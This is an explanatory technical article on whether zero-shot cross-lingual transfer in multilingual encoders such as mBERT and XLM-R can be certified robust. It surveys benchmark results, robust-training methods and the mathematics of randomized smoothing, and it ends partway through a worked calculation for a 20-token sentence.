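# Certified robustness of cross-lingual transfer models to language differences

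## What is cross-lingual transfer, and what would certifying it mean?

Cross-lingual transfer means training a language model on labelled examples in one language, the source language, and then using it in another, the target language. Developers rely on it because labelled data is expensive and mostly in English, while their users write in many languages. Certified robustness comes from a separate area of machine learning that developed around image classifiers. It aims to prove mathematically that a model's prediction stays the same under any change to the input within stated limits.

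Certifying cross-lingual transfer would mean proving that a model's prediction stays the same when the language of its input changes. Researchers have trained models to tolerate such changes, and they have certified text classifiers against edits within one language, but no published certificate appears to cover a change of language itself.

### An English classifier with Swahili users

A classifier for natural language inference takes two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and outputs one of three labels: entailment if the premise implies the hypothesis, contradiction if the premise rules it out, and neutral otherwise. Its developers might have many labelled English pairs but none in Swahili. A Swahili speaker might then enter a premise about an automatic weapon made of plastic, with the hypothesis "Inadumu zaidi kuliko silaha ya chuma", roughly "It lasts longer than a metal weapon".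 The right label is neutral, since the premise doesn't establish which weapon lasts longer.

A neural network computes with numbers, so a program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are common words or fragments of rarer ones. It might keep "metal" whole and cut "Inadumu" into "Ina" and "dumu". *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale* (Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) introduced XLM-R, a widely used model with a single vocabulary of 250,000 tokens for 100 languages. The network turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that one can treat as a point in space. Each embedding has 768 numbers in the smaller version of XLM-R and 1,024 in the larger. The network's layers then revise every embedding based on the surrounding tokens.

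A network that does this for many languages in one shared space is a multilingual encoder. XLM-R and the older mBERT, a multilingual version of Google's BERT, learned by predicting hidden tokens in ordinary text in each language, without matched translations. Words with similar meanings in different languages nevertheless tend to end up near each other. The developers of the inference classifier put a small classification layer on top of the encoder and fine-tune, or further train, the whole network on their English pairs. If Swahili sentences lie close to their English counterparts, the decisions learned in English should carry over.

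Zero-shot cross-lingual transfer means using a model in a target language for which it had no labelled examples of the task. Under the usual protocol, as the benchmark *XTREME-R* (2021) describes it, pretraining may use text in any language, but fine-tuning uses only English.

Cross-lingual transfer depends mostly on multilingual pretraining. Tang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Clean Accuracy*, fine-tuned several encoders on 20,000 English inference pairs and tested them in German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese. BERT, pretrained on English, got 76.8% right in English and averaged 37.6% in the other five languages, where guessing would give about 33%. Multilingual BERT (mBERT) got 74.2% in English and averaged 67.5% in the other five.

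Swahili is a harder target than any of those five. The XLM-R paper gives these accuracies, in per cent, for inference models fine-tuned on English:

| Encoder | English | French | Swahili | Mean of 15 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT | 82.1 | 73.8 | 50.4 | 66.3 |
| XLM-R, smaller version | 85.8 | 79.7 | 66.5 | 76.2 |
| XLM-R, larger version | 89.1 | 84.1 | 73.9 | 80.9 |

The researchers used labelled development data in the target languages to choose which saved version of each model to test, so these runs were not quite zero-shot. That probably matters little for mBERT. Huang, Ahmad and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer Learning via Robust Training*, tuned their models on English data alone and still got 50.0% in Swahili, averaged over ten runs.

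The gap also appears on tasks other than inference. *XTREME* (Hu, Ruder and colleagues, 2020) tested transfer on nine tasks across 40 languages and found that models matched people on many tasks in English but fell well short after transfer, with a wide spread between languages. Encoders have improved since. *mmBERT* (Marone, Weller and colleagues, 2025) pretrained an encoder on more than 1,800 languages and reported a mean inference accuracy of 77.1%, against 74.6% for the smaller XLM-R in the paper's own runs. But the raw text is still imbalanced. In *ModernELECTRA* (2026), English supplies 47.5% of the tokens in the multilingual encoder's main training stage, while Swahili is one of four languages with so little text that the developers allowed documents to repeat up to five times.

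### XNLI and PAWS-X

Most of the evidence on transfer in classification comes from two test sets. The inference figures above all come from *XNLI*, which Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2018) built in 15 languages. They took 250 English sentences from each of ten kinds of text, such as telephone conversations, government documents and fiction, and asked crowdworkers to write three hypotheses for each sentence, one per label. Four other workers relabelled every pair, and the researchers kept the majority label. Professional translators then translated the 7,500 English pairs into the other 14 languages, working on premises and hypotheses separately so that neither would influence the translation of the other. The researchers copied the English labels to the translated pairs.

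*PAWS-X* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) tests paraphrase identification, the task of deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing. The sentences in each pair share nearly all their words, as in "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York", so a model that ignores word order does badly. The set covers English and six other languages (French, Spanish, German, Chinese, Japanese and Korean), but not Swahili. The training data is 49,401 English pairs. Human translators were given 4,000 evaluation pairs for each of the six languages, and 23,659 translated pairs remained after the researchers dropped the few that could not be translated. The translated pairs again kept their English labels. Zero-shot mBERT scored 85.2% in French and 70.5% in Japanese. Always answering "not a paraphrase" would score about 55%.

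So every non-English test item in both sets is a translation from English. This is convenient for studying robustness, because each item exists in all the languages with the same label, so one can check whether a prediction changed. It also limits what the scores mean, because a translated American phone call is not what a Swahili speaker would type. The XNLI paper acknowledges that a translated corpus leaves out differences of culture and style.

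The larger XLM-R is right on 89.1% of the English items and 73.9% of their Swahili translations. It must therefore answer at least 15.2% of the items correctly in English and wrongly in Swahili, so its prediction changes on at least that share. For mBERT the minimum is 31.7%. No method could validly certify that the predictions on those items stay the same under translation into Swahili.

### Measured robustness and certified robustness

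Testers usually check a classifier's robustness by attacking it: they swap synonyms, insert words or add typing errors, and count how often the label changes. A good result means that no attack tried so far succeeded. *Text-CRS* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2023), a study of certificates for text classifiers, points out that defences supported only by such empirical tests work against particular attacks and can fail once an attacker adapts. Testers can also try only a small share of the possible changes. A ten-word sentence with five synonyms for each word has 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, versions, so testing ten thousand covers less than 0.02% of them.

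A certificate covers all of them. Write $f$ for the classifier, $x$ for one input, and $S(x)$ for the perturbation set, meaning the altered versions of $x$ over which the prediction should stay the same. A pointwise certificate for $x$ is a proof that

$$f(x') = f(x) \quad \text{for every } x' \in S(x).$$

The set is often a ball containing all points within distance $R$ of the input's embedding. The certified radius is the largest $R$ for which the proof succeeds. Randomized smoothing is one way to obtain such a radius. It classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes the majority label.

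Huang and colleagues supply the link to translation. They compare the English "this is a cat" with the French "Ceci est un chat" and call the vector difference between the two representations δ, the embedding difference. When transfer works, the classifier gives the same label at both points. When it fails although δ is small, the failure has exactly the form of an adversarial example, a tiny alteration that flips a prediction. If δ were always shorter than the certified radius, transfer could not change a prediction. (Their own models aim at wide regions of stable prediction but carry no proof of them.)

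For the Swahili user, such a certificate would mean that she gets the same answer as an English speaker who asks the same question, provided that the English version lies in the perturbation set around her sentence. It would not guarantee that the answer is right. If the model mislabels the English pair, the certificate guarantees the same mistake in Swahili. In the extreme case, a useless classifier that answers "neutral" to everything has an infinite certified radius everywhere, because its predictions never change.

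Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model both classifies correctly and certifies at a given radius. With $n$ test inputs $x_i$, correct labels $y_i$ and certified radii $R_i$, the certified accuracy at radius $r$ is

$$\frac{1}{n}\,\#\{\, i : f(x_i) = y_i \ \text{and} \ R_i \ge r \,\}.$$

A classifier that always predicts "neutral" has a certified accuracy of about one third on XNLI at every radius, so even certified accuracy needs to be compared with chance. Certified accuracy computed on English inputs applies to Swahili only if the translations lie inside the certified balls and have the same correct labels as the originals.

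### Writing down the set of translations

A proof about every member of $S(x)$ needs a definition of $S(x)$. For an image, the definition can be "no pixel changes by more than 2%". Some edits to text are nearly as easy to define. Zhang and colleagues formally define four: replacing words with synonyms from a list, moving words to new positions, inserting words, and deleting words. Given a sentence $x$ and a synonym list, a computer can check whether another sentence belongs to $S(x)$.

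"All faithful Swahili translations of this sentence" has no such definition. A translation replaces every word, usually changes the number of words, and often changes their order. The cat example does not show this because both sentences have four words in matching order. Huang and colleagues say they assume matching word order to keep the explanation simple. In the Swahili hypothesis above, the single word "Inadumu" translates "It lasts", so a word-by-word δ does not exist for that pair without a further rule about which vectors to compare.

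Faithfulness is also a matter of judgement, and translators differ. In one PAWS-X pair, German translators rendered "Slovak" as "Slovak" in one sentence and "Slowake" in the other. In another, a Chinese translator left the names of some American councils in English in one sentence, while another version wrote them in Chinese. These differences seem defensible, but in XNLI the English "upright" became "sitting upright" in Chinese, which turned an entailment into a contradiction. A useful perturbation set must include variations like the first two and exclude changes like the third, and only a competent reader of both languages can tell them apart.

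What one can do is pick a stand-in that has a definition. The candidates fail in different ways:

- The output of one machine translation system is a finite list, so checking the classifier on each entry amounts to a proof. It covers that system's sentences and none that a person would write differently.
- Word-by-word replacement from a bilingual dictionary also gives a set that a program can enumerate, though many of its members are not sentences of any language.
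- A ball in the embedding space suits the mathematics best. Whether it contains the translations is an empirical matter, and it may well contain other things too.

Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, call this problem with the ball the embedding gap. A verifier proves facts about regions of space, but users care about sentences, and most points in a region correspond to no sentence. Nor can we run the encoder backwards to list the sentences that a region contains. Their running example is a chatbot that must recognise when someone asks whether it is human, a question with a near-infinite number of phrasings even in English. A region meant to contain such questions can also include a sentence that only looks like one. They asked a language model to rephrase a message in which a user says he likes chatting to humans and asks "are you one?", and it returned a question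 about whether the listener enjoys conversation. If the encoder puts that sentence in the region, the proof guarantees the wrong label for it. Adding a second language gives the encoder more opportunities to make this kind of error.

### Guarantees about averages

Two other kinds of guarantee do not require a perturbation set. Both concern error rates over many inputs, so they are weaker for someone asking a single question, but they may be the only guarantees available.

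A distributional bound is a guaranteed limit on average error when the data distribution changes by a stated amount. Let $P$ be the distribution of English inputs with their correct labels, and $Q$ the same for Swahili. The plainest bound of this type uses total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ give to any one event. Making an error is an event, so

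$$\text{error}_Q(f) \le \text{error}_P(f) + TV(P,Q).$$

With the larger XLM-R's English error of 10.9% and a distance of 0.2, the Swahili error could be at most 30.9%. This calculation requires knowing the distance, or at least an upper limit on it. English and Swahili have almost no sentences in common, so the distance between their raw text is close to 1, and the bound allows an error of 100%. Comparing encoder vectors instead could reduce the distance a lot. But $P$ and $Q$ include the labels, and nobody can measure how the Swahili labels are distributed without having some. Any useful bound of this kind has to replace those missing labels with an assumption. With such a bound, the Swahili user would know a limit on the share of all Swahili inputs that the model gets wrong.

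A statistical guarantee is a limit on error that holds with a stated probability if new data resemble the calibration data, a labelled sample that the developers set aside for the purpose. The developers might then tell users, with 95% confidence, that the model errs on at most 30% of inputs like the ones in the sample. This claim would be meaningful to the Swahili user if the sample consisted of real Swahili queries. If the sample were in English, her queries would not resemble it, so the guarantee would not cover the transfer from English to Swahili that worries her.

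### The Clopper–Pearson bound

The simplest statistical guarantee is a bound on a proportion, and the standard tool for it is a method that the statisticians Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson published in 1934. Suppose a classifier gets 19 of 20 labelled Swahili pairs right. Its true accuracy $p$ on the population behind the sample could be 95%, but it could easily be lower, with a lucky draw. The Clopper–Pearson lower bound is the value of $p$ at which a result this good or better would happen only 5% of the time:

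$$p^{20} + 20\,p^{19}(1-p) = 0.05.$$

The first term is the chance of 20 correct answers and the second is the chance of exactly 19. The solution is $p \approx 0.784$. Any lower accuracy would make a result this good even less likely, so the developers can claim an accuracy of at least 78.4% with 95% confidence. If all 20 answers had been right, the equation would be $p^{20} = 0.05$ and the bound would be 0.861. A larger sample raises the bound much more than a perfect score does. With 950 correct answers out of 1,000, the observed accuracy is still 95%, but the bound rises to about 0.937.

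The method uses exact binomial probabilities, so it is valid for samples of any size. The draws must be independent and come from the population that the claim is about. A thousand Swahili items from XNLI would support a claim about crowdsourced English text translated into Swahili, but would not by themselves support a claim about what users in Nairobi or Dar es Salaam type.

Randomized smoothing uses the same bound in a pointwise certificate, where the proportion is the share of noisy copies of one input that receive the majority label. The noise samples are independent because a computer generates them, and counting the majority label doesn't require correct labels. The certified radius depends on the lower bound rather than the observed share. Even if all 1,000 noisy copies agree, the bound at 99.9% confidence is 0.993, so the radius stays finite however stable the classifier is.

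## Does training against perturbations help a model transfer?

Training a model to tolerate small changes to English inputs makes it slightly more accurate in most other languages. Huang and colleagues showed this for mBERT in 2021, and later researchers mostly found smaller gains with similar perturbations on XLM-R. The training shares methods and vocabulary with certification, but it isn't certification because it provides no proof about any single input.

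### A failed transfer as an adversarial example

Suppose the encoder turns an English sentence into the vectors $v_1,\dots,v_n$, one per token, and its French translation into $u_1,\dots,u_n$. Huang and colleagues subtract them token by token, so that the embedding difference δ consists of the vectors $\delta_i = u_i - v_i$. (Their paper subtracts in the opposite order, which changes no lengths.) If $E_{src}$ stands for all the English vectors together and $E_{tgt}$ for all the French ones, a failed transfer satisfies

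$$f(E_{tgt}) = f(E_{src} + \delta) \neq f(E_{src}), \quad \text{where every } \|\delta_i\| \text{ is small.}$$

An adversarial perturbation satisfies the same condition, but an attacker chooses it to cause an error, whereas δ results from where the encoder places two languages.

The subtraction requires a sentence and its translation to have the same number of tokens in matching order, but few real translations meet this condition. The equation also assumes that each $\delta_i$ is small, but the paper reports no measurements of these differences. Even small differences add up across a sentence. If each of 25 tokens moves by a distance of 1, the sentence moves by $\sqrt{25} = 5$, and a certificate for the whole sentence would have to cover that distance.

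### Three training methods

If failed transfers look like adversarial examples, defences against adversarial examples might prevent some of these failures. Huang and colleagues tried three such defences, all of which use only English data.

Adversarial training prepares the model for the worst perturbation within a limit ε. For each English example $x$ with label $y$, the algorithm looks for the perturbation that raises the loss $\mathcal{L}$ (the model's penalty for a bad answer) the most, and then adjusts the model to do better on it:

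$$\min_f \sum_{(x,y)} \; \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \varepsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(f(\text{Enc}(x)+\delta),\, y\big).$$

Here $\text{Enc}(x)$ is the encoder's representation of the sentence, and the limit allows each coordinate of each vector to move by at most ε.

Random perturbation draws δ uniformly from the same kind of box at each training step, rather than searching for it, and trains the model on the result. The researchers tried boxes of size 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1 for both methods.

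Synonym augmentation changes the words themselves. For example, "This restaurant looks beautiful and its food is great" might become "This restaurant looks pretty and its food is nice", with the same label. The researchers made ten altered copies of each PAWS-X example and three of each XNLI example. They took each word's synonyms from its nearest neighbours in an older set of English word vectors. The method needs no dictionary or translations for the target language, which makes it attractive for languages such as Swahili.

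### Results with mBERT

The researchers trained each version of mBERT ten times with different random seeds and chose all settings on English validation data. These are the average accuracies, in per cent:

| Training | PAWS-X, 7 languages | XNLI, 15 languages | XNLI English | XNLI Swahili | XNLI Thai |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 83.4 | 66.0 | 82.3 | 50.0 | 53.0 |
| Adversarial | 84.0 | 66.0 | 81.9 | 48.8 | 50.6 |
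| Random noise | 85.5 | 66.0 | 82.6 | 48.4 | 50.5 |
| Synonyms | 85.4 | 67.6 | 81.0 | 51.1 | 55.7 |

Only synonym augmentation helped on both test sets. On XNLI, it produced statistically significant gains in 12 of the 14 target languages. The average gain across all 14 was about 1.7 points, but the English score fell by 1.3 points.

Training with random noise worked well on PAWS-X but left the XNLI average unchanged and made Swahili and Thai results worse. For a Swahili user, the Swahili result matters more than the average. With standard training, the gap between English and Swahili accuracy means that at least 32.3% of predictions change between the two languages. Training with random noise raises this minimum to 34.2%, while training with synonyms lowers it to 29.9%.

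Huang and colleagues also found that languages further from English, as measured by a database of linguistic features, gained more. On PAWS-X, training with synonyms added 4.1 points in Korean and 4.0 in Japanese, but 0.6 in Spanish. They suggest that δ is longer for distant languages, which leaves more failures for robust training to fix. But a model that makes more errors also has more room to improve. Relative to standard mBERT, errors fell by about 16% in Korean, Japanese and German, though German is one of the languages closest to English. The pattern holds up better on XNLI by this measure, with about 7% fewer errors in Hindi and 2% fewer in French, though Swahili is an exception at about 2%.

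The gains were larger when the two sentences were in different languages, such as an English premise with an Arabic hypothesis. Averaged over mixed pairs in PAWS-X, accuracy rose from about 69% to 75% with random noise and 76% with synonyms. On XNLI, random noise added nearly two points for mixed pairs but nothing when both sentences were in the same language. A plausible reason is that when the model compares the sentences, a shift partly cancels if both share it, but not if it affects only one. But accuracy on English–Swahili pairs remained low. Standard mBERT scored 41.1% with the languages in one order and 54.2% in the other, and synonyms raised these figures only to 41.9% and 56.7%.

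None of the three methods deals with word order. In a separate test on PAWS-X, the researchers made altered copies by swapping neighbouring words with a probability of 10%. They report an average of 83.5%, barely above standard training, but the seven language scores they print for this model average 84.0%, so one of the figures must be wrong. Japanese, Korean and Chinese improved by between one and three points, while English and Spanish got slightly worse. PAWS-X was probably an unlucky choice, because the labels of many of its pairs depend on word order, and training on shuffled words with unchanged labels makes the model less sensitive to it.

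### Average-case and worst-case noise

To explain why random noise helps more than adversarial training, Huang and colleagues argue that language differences are not designed to fool the classifier, so training for the average perturbation should suit them better than training for the worst one.

Worst-case noise can change a classifier's score far more than random noise typically does. Suppose the score is the sum of a vector's 768 coordinates. The worst perturbation in the box pushes every coordinate in the same direction and changes the score by 768ε. Random noise pushes some coordinates up and others down, so most of it cancels, and the typical change is only about 16ε. In this example, training against the worst case exposes the model to a change about 48 times as large as the one random noise typically causes.

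*A Simple and Effective Method to Improve Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer Learning* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier findings that sentences in mBERT's space cluster by language family. If so, part of the δ caused by a change of language is a systematic shift that many sentences share, and noise that is equally likely to go in any direction will rarely resemble it.

The results only partly support the explanation. Random noise beat adversarial training by 1.5 points on PAWS-X, but the two tied on XNLI, and both lowered accuracy in Swahili and Thai. The noise size could also account for some of the difference, because the researchers chose it on English data, which contains no information about how far Swahili is from English. Random noise may also simply be an easier way to train, since Aghajanyan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2020), in *Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational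 Collapse*, found that it matched or beat adversarial methods on English tasks, with no change of language, while using less computation.

Huang and colleagues' second hypothesis fits their data better. They suspect that the region in which predictions should stay stable looks more like the shape spanned by a word's neighbours than a ball or a box. Synonyms move a vector in directions that correspond to real words, which would explain why only synonyms helped on XNLI.

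### Newer encoders

mBERT was already an old encoder in 2021. With synonym augmentation it reached 67.6% on XNLI, while the smaller XLM-R gets about 75% with ordinary training. So a developer would gain far more by replacing the encoder than by training the old one robustly, and it matters whether the technique still helps on the newer one.

Ding and colleagues reran synonym augmentation on the smaller XLM-R and gained 0.5 points on XNLI and 0.6 on PAWS-X, less than a third of the gains on mBERT. Swahili gained more than the average, rising from 65.0% to 66.5%. They argue that English synonyms produce stable regions that stay too close to the English cluster. Their own method pushes the embeddings of a sentence and its synonym version apart during training, while keeping the attention patterns (how strongly each token draws on the others) similar. With this method, XLM-R scored 75.8% on XNLI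 and 87.1% on PAWS-X, compared with 74.8% and 85.7% with standard training. They also report a 4.2-point improvement for mBERT on PAWS-X over an older published baseline, but the improvement over the rerun by Huang and colleagues is 2.8 points.

Noise can also enter the training in a different way. Aghajanyan and colleagues add a penalty whenever the model's output probabilities change under noise. With $p(x)$ for those probabilities and $z$ for random noise, they minimise

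$$\mathcal{L} + \lambda\,\big[\,KL(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+z)) + KL(p(x+z)\,\|\,p(x))\,\big],$$

where $KL$ measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and λ sets the strength of the penalty. They named this method R3F. On the larger XLM-R it raised the XNLI average from 80.9% to 81.2%, but Swahili fell from 73.9% to 72.6%. The baseline is the score from the original XLM-R paper, so a difference of 0.3 could easily come from details of the training runs.

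*Consistency Regularization for Cross-Lingual Fine-Tuning* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2021) used the same kind of penalty to compare several perturbations on the smaller XLM-R: Gaussian noise (random numbers from a bell curve), mixed-language text made by replacing English words with translations from bilingual dictionaries, and full machine translations.

| Encoder | Perturbation in training | Source | XNLI, standard | XNLI, perturbed |
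|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT | English synonyms | Huang and colleagues | 66.0 | 67.6 |
| XLM-R, smaller | English synonyms | Ding and colleagues | 74.8 | 75.3 |
| XLM-R, smaller | Gaussian noise, no penalty | Zheng and colleagues | 74.9 | 74.7 |
| XLM-R, smaller | Gaussian noise, with penalty | Zheng and colleagues | 74.9 | 76.3 |
| XLM-R, smaller | Mixed-language text, with penalty | Zheng and colleagues | 74.9 | 77.6 |
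| XLM-R, smaller | Machine translation, with penalty | Zheng and colleagues | 74.9 | 79.7 |
| XLM-R, larger | Random noise, with penalty | Aghajanyan and colleagues | 80.9 | 81.2 |

Gaussian noise did not help as extra training examples, but it added 1.4 points when used with the penalty. Perturbations that contained real words from other languages added more, and full translations added the most. However, machine translation supplies labelled text in the target languages, so the translation result is no longer zero-shot transfer. Zheng and colleagues also tuned their settings on development data from all the languages, while Huang and colleagues used only English.

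Results on dialects are similar. Srivastava and Chiang (2023), in *Fine-Tuning BERT with Character-Level Noise for Zero-Shot Transfer to Dialects*, found that random changes to letters helped most when the task depended on surface cues and the two languages shared many words. *Different Perturbations, Different Mechanisms* (2026) reports a similar benefit for dialects of German, Italian and Arabic in decoder-only models, which generate text one token at a time. Letter noise was most often the best strategy tested, but the best one varied by language and task. Dialects often differ from the standard language in spelling, which letter noise imitates fairly well, but it would poorly imitate the change from English to Swahili.

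Research on transfer now covers much larger models. *Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer using Prefix-Based Adaptation* (A, Sen and colleagues, 2025) studies transfer from English to more than 35 languages in decoder-only models with up to 24 billion parameters. Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison of adversarial, random and synonym training on such models, or on recent encoders such as mmBERT.

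### Margin and flatness

Robust training should make a model's decisions less sensitive to small changes, so measuring that sensitivity might help predict transfer. In *Generalization Measures for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Bassi, Ataman and Cho (2024) tested two such measures on models they had fine-tuned in English.

The margin of a prediction is the probability the model gives the correct label minus the highest probability it gives any other label. Bassi and colleagues averaged the margin over a test set. Across the languages of XNLI, the correlation between average margin and accuracy was between 0.80 and 0.95, depending on the model and training method. On PAWS-X it was at least 0.995.

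These strong correlations follow almost directly from the definition of margin. An item's margin is positive exactly when the model gets the item right, so a more accurate model will usually have a higher average margin. Calculating the margin also requires correct labels in the target language, and anyone who has those can measure accuracy directly.

A large margin doesn't imply a large certified radius either. The margin is a difference between outputs and the radius is a distance between inputs, so converting one into the other requires a limit on how fast the outputs can change. If the gap between the top two scores is $m$, and it can shrink by at most $K$ per unit of distance, the prediction cannot change within a radius of $m/K$. A useful $K$ is hard to find for a whole encoder, but Aghajanyan and colleagues enforce a limit on the classification layer in R4F, a variant of their method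 that rescales the layer's weights so that its output never moves further than its input. The gap between two scores can then shrink by at most $\sqrt{2}$ per unit, so a gap of 2 would guarantee the prediction within a distance of about 1.41. They don't calculate such radii, which would apply only to the encoder's output vector. One would still have to show that the Swahili sentence's vector lies within the radius.

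Bassi and colleagues' other measure was sharpness, the rise in a model's loss after a small change to its weights. A model with low sharpness is in a flat region of the loss, where nearby weights work about as well. Sharpness correlated negatively with accuracy in every test, with coefficients ranging from −0.29 to −0.85.

There is a mathematical link between changing weights and changing inputs. A layer that multiplies its input $x$ by a weight matrix $W$ responds to an input change δ with an output change of $W\delta$. Changing the weights by

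$$E = \frac{W\delta\,x^{\top}}{\|x\|^2}$$

has the same effect, because $Ex = W\delta$. So if the model tolerates every small weight change on a given sentence, it also tolerates some changes to that sentence. But each sentence needs its own $E$, whereas sharpness measures what happens to the average loss when one weight change applies to all sentences at once. A flat model can still have individual sentences very close to a decision boundary.

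Flatness in English may also be a poor guide to other languages. *Zero-shot Cross-lingual Transfer is Under-specified Optimization* (2022) reports that models with similarly low error in English can have very different errors in the target language. Training on English tends to produce models whose target-language error changes a lot when the weights change slightly, and the training algorithm cannot detect this from the English data.

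In *TRAM*, Sherborne, Saphra and colleagues (2023) combined the two kinds of stability. Their algorithm looks for weights in a flat region and sets the size of that region by how much the model's predictions change, for instance when noise is added to the input. They report better zero-shot cross-lingual transfer than methods that pursue only one kind of stability. They also argue that a proven error bound from earlier work on flatness applies to their algorithm. That bound concerns new data from the same distribution as the training data, so for a model trained on English pairs it would cover new English pairs but not Swahili.

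### Robust training without a certificate

Huang and colleagues call both random perturbation and synonym augmentation "randomized smoothing", like the certification method, and they do define the smoothed classifier $g$ in the usual way, as the label that the base classifier gives most often under noise:

$$g(\text{Enc}(x)) = \arg\max_c \; P_\delta\big(f(\text{Enc}(x)+\delta) = c\big).$$

A certificate would require taking this vote for each test sentence and bounding the majority's share. Huang and colleagues instead train a single network with noise and treat it as an approximation of $g$. They report no certified radius and describe no voting at test time. The instructions for the code they released as *Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Text Classification with Robust Training* don't mention voting either.

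The paper is also unclear about where the noise is added. Its formulas add noise to $\text{Enc}(x)$, the encoder's output, but its introduction describes noise in the input embeddings. The released code doesn't resolve this because it supports only synonym augmentation.

Where the noise is added would matter a great deal for a certificate. Noise added at the input has to pass through the whole encoder, and the resulting radius would apply to token embeddings, so the problem of unequal sentence lengths would remain. At the output, a classifier built on mBERT usually reads only one vector, the one for a marker at the start of the text. Both languages have exactly one such vector, so δ would be well defined whatever the word order. The proof would then be much easier, but it would not show how far the encoder moves that vector when the language changes.

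As of October 2026, no published certificate appears to treat a change of language as the perturbation. The nearest work measures robustness only on test sentences and gives no guarantee for others. *The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)* (2026) tests how well text-embedding models handle translated sentences, including pairs whose two sentences are translated into different languages. *Is Robustness Transferable across Languages in Multilingual Neural Machine Translation?* (2023) examines whether a translation system trained to resist typing errors in one language pair also resists them in others.

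## Can randomized smoothing cover the distance between languages?

Randomized smoothing probably can't cover the distance between a sentence and its translation when it adds noise to every token. It comes closer when it adds noise to a single vector for the whole sentence, but a simpler calculation often gives the same guarantee in that case. Either way, applying the guarantee requires knowing how far the translation is from the original, and anyone who knows that can usually just run the classifier on the translation.

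### How smoothing produces a radius

Smoothing certifies the majority vote over noisy copies of an input, not the original network's answer. A small shift of the input barely changes the cloud of noisy copies, so it can barely change the vote. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, turned this idea into an exact guarantee that assumes nothing about the network. Their procedure for an input $x$ has four steps:

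1. Make 100 copies of $x$, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate, and run the base classifier on each copy. The most common label becomes the candidate.
2. Repeat this with 100,000 fresh copies and count how many get the candidate label. (Reusing the first batch would favour a label that had been lucky in it.)
3. Compute the Clopper–Pearson lower bound $p$ on the candidate's true share of the vote, at 99.9% confidence.
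4. If $p$ is above ½, return the candidate label and the certified radius. Otherwise abstain.

The radius is

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share $p$ of the curve to its left. With σ = 0.5 and $p$ = 0.99, $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is 2.33 and the radius is 1.16. The smoothed classifier then gives the same label at every point less than 1.16 from $x$ in ordinary Euclidean distance. The chance that unlucky sampling produced an invalid radius is at most 0.1%.

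This is the two-class form of the theorem. With more labels, the procedure treats all the others as one class with a share of $1-p$, which gives a valid but conservative radius. The general formula uses a separate upper bound $p_B$ on the runner-up's share and gives $R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$.

To see why the theorem holds, suppose the input moves by δ. The noisy copies form the same cloud as before, now centred on $x+\delta$. All we know about the base classifier is that it gave the candidate label to a share $p$ of the old cloud. In the worst case, the region with that label is the one that holds as little of the new cloud as possible. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about statistical tests, identifies this region as everything on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to δ. Only the noise along δ then matters, so the problem shrinks to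 a single bell curve. The boundary lies $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ from $x$, and after a move of length $\|\delta\|$ towards it the label keeps a share of

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\right).$$

This share stays above ½ exactly when $\|\delta\| < \sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$. In the example above, a shift of 1 leaves the label with at least 63% of the vote, while a shift of 1.5 could leave it with as little as 25%.

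Cohen and colleagues also prove that $p$ alone can't certify a larger radius. For any longer shift, some base classifier has the same vote shares at $x$ but a different smoothed prediction after the shift. A translation outside the radius may well keep its label, but no one can prove that from $p$ alone.

Sampling also limits the radius. If all $n$ copies agree, the lower bound on the probability of that answer, at 99.9% confidence, is $0.001^{1/n}$. For 100,000 copies this is 0.99993, so the radius can't exceed about 3.81σ. With 10,000 copies the maximum is 3.20σ, and with 1,000 it is 2.46σ. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) argues that 100 to 1,000 times fewer samples are often enough, with little loss. That seems right for ordinary inputs. If 90% of the copies agree, going from 100,000 copies to 1,000 reduces the radius only from about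 1.26σ to 1.11σ. The loss is much greater when nearly all the copies agree, which is when the radius is large.

More noise gives a larger radius for the same $p$, but it makes the votes less unanimous. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of a set of photographs at a radius of 0.5, but only 12% at a radius of 3. The noise level that worked best for the larger radius cut ordinary accuracy from 67% to 44%.

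The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, so the system would also have to answer a Swahili speaker by taking a vote over noisy copies of her input. That vote may be almost tied near the edge of the certified ball, and a system that uses few copies will then abstain. On the photographs, at a low noise level, the voting procedure abstained on 12% of inputs with 100 copies and on 1% with 10,000.

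### A sentence of 20 tokens

The following calculation applies this theorem but is not a published result. Suppose an English sentence and its translation both have 20 tokens in matching order, and each token's vector moves by a distance of 1. The whole sentence then moves by √20, or about 4.47. With σ = 1 and the same label on all 100,000 samples, the largest certifiable radius is about 3.81, which is too small to cover the translation. Under these assumptions, the certificate could cover sentences of at most 14 tokens.

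Certifying a distance of 4.47 would require either keeping σ = 1 and taking about 1.8 million samples, all of which agree, or raising σ to 1.18 and still getting unanimous votes despite the added noise. With σ = 1, the noise in each 768-number token vector already has a length of about 28, against a displacement of 1. Noise much larger than the perturbation is normal in smoothing, and Cohen and colleagues point out that images tolerate more of it at higher resolution. Neighbouring pixels are largely redundant, so a network can average much of the noise away. A longer sentence is less likely to help, because the label can depend on a single "not" that the other words don't repeat.

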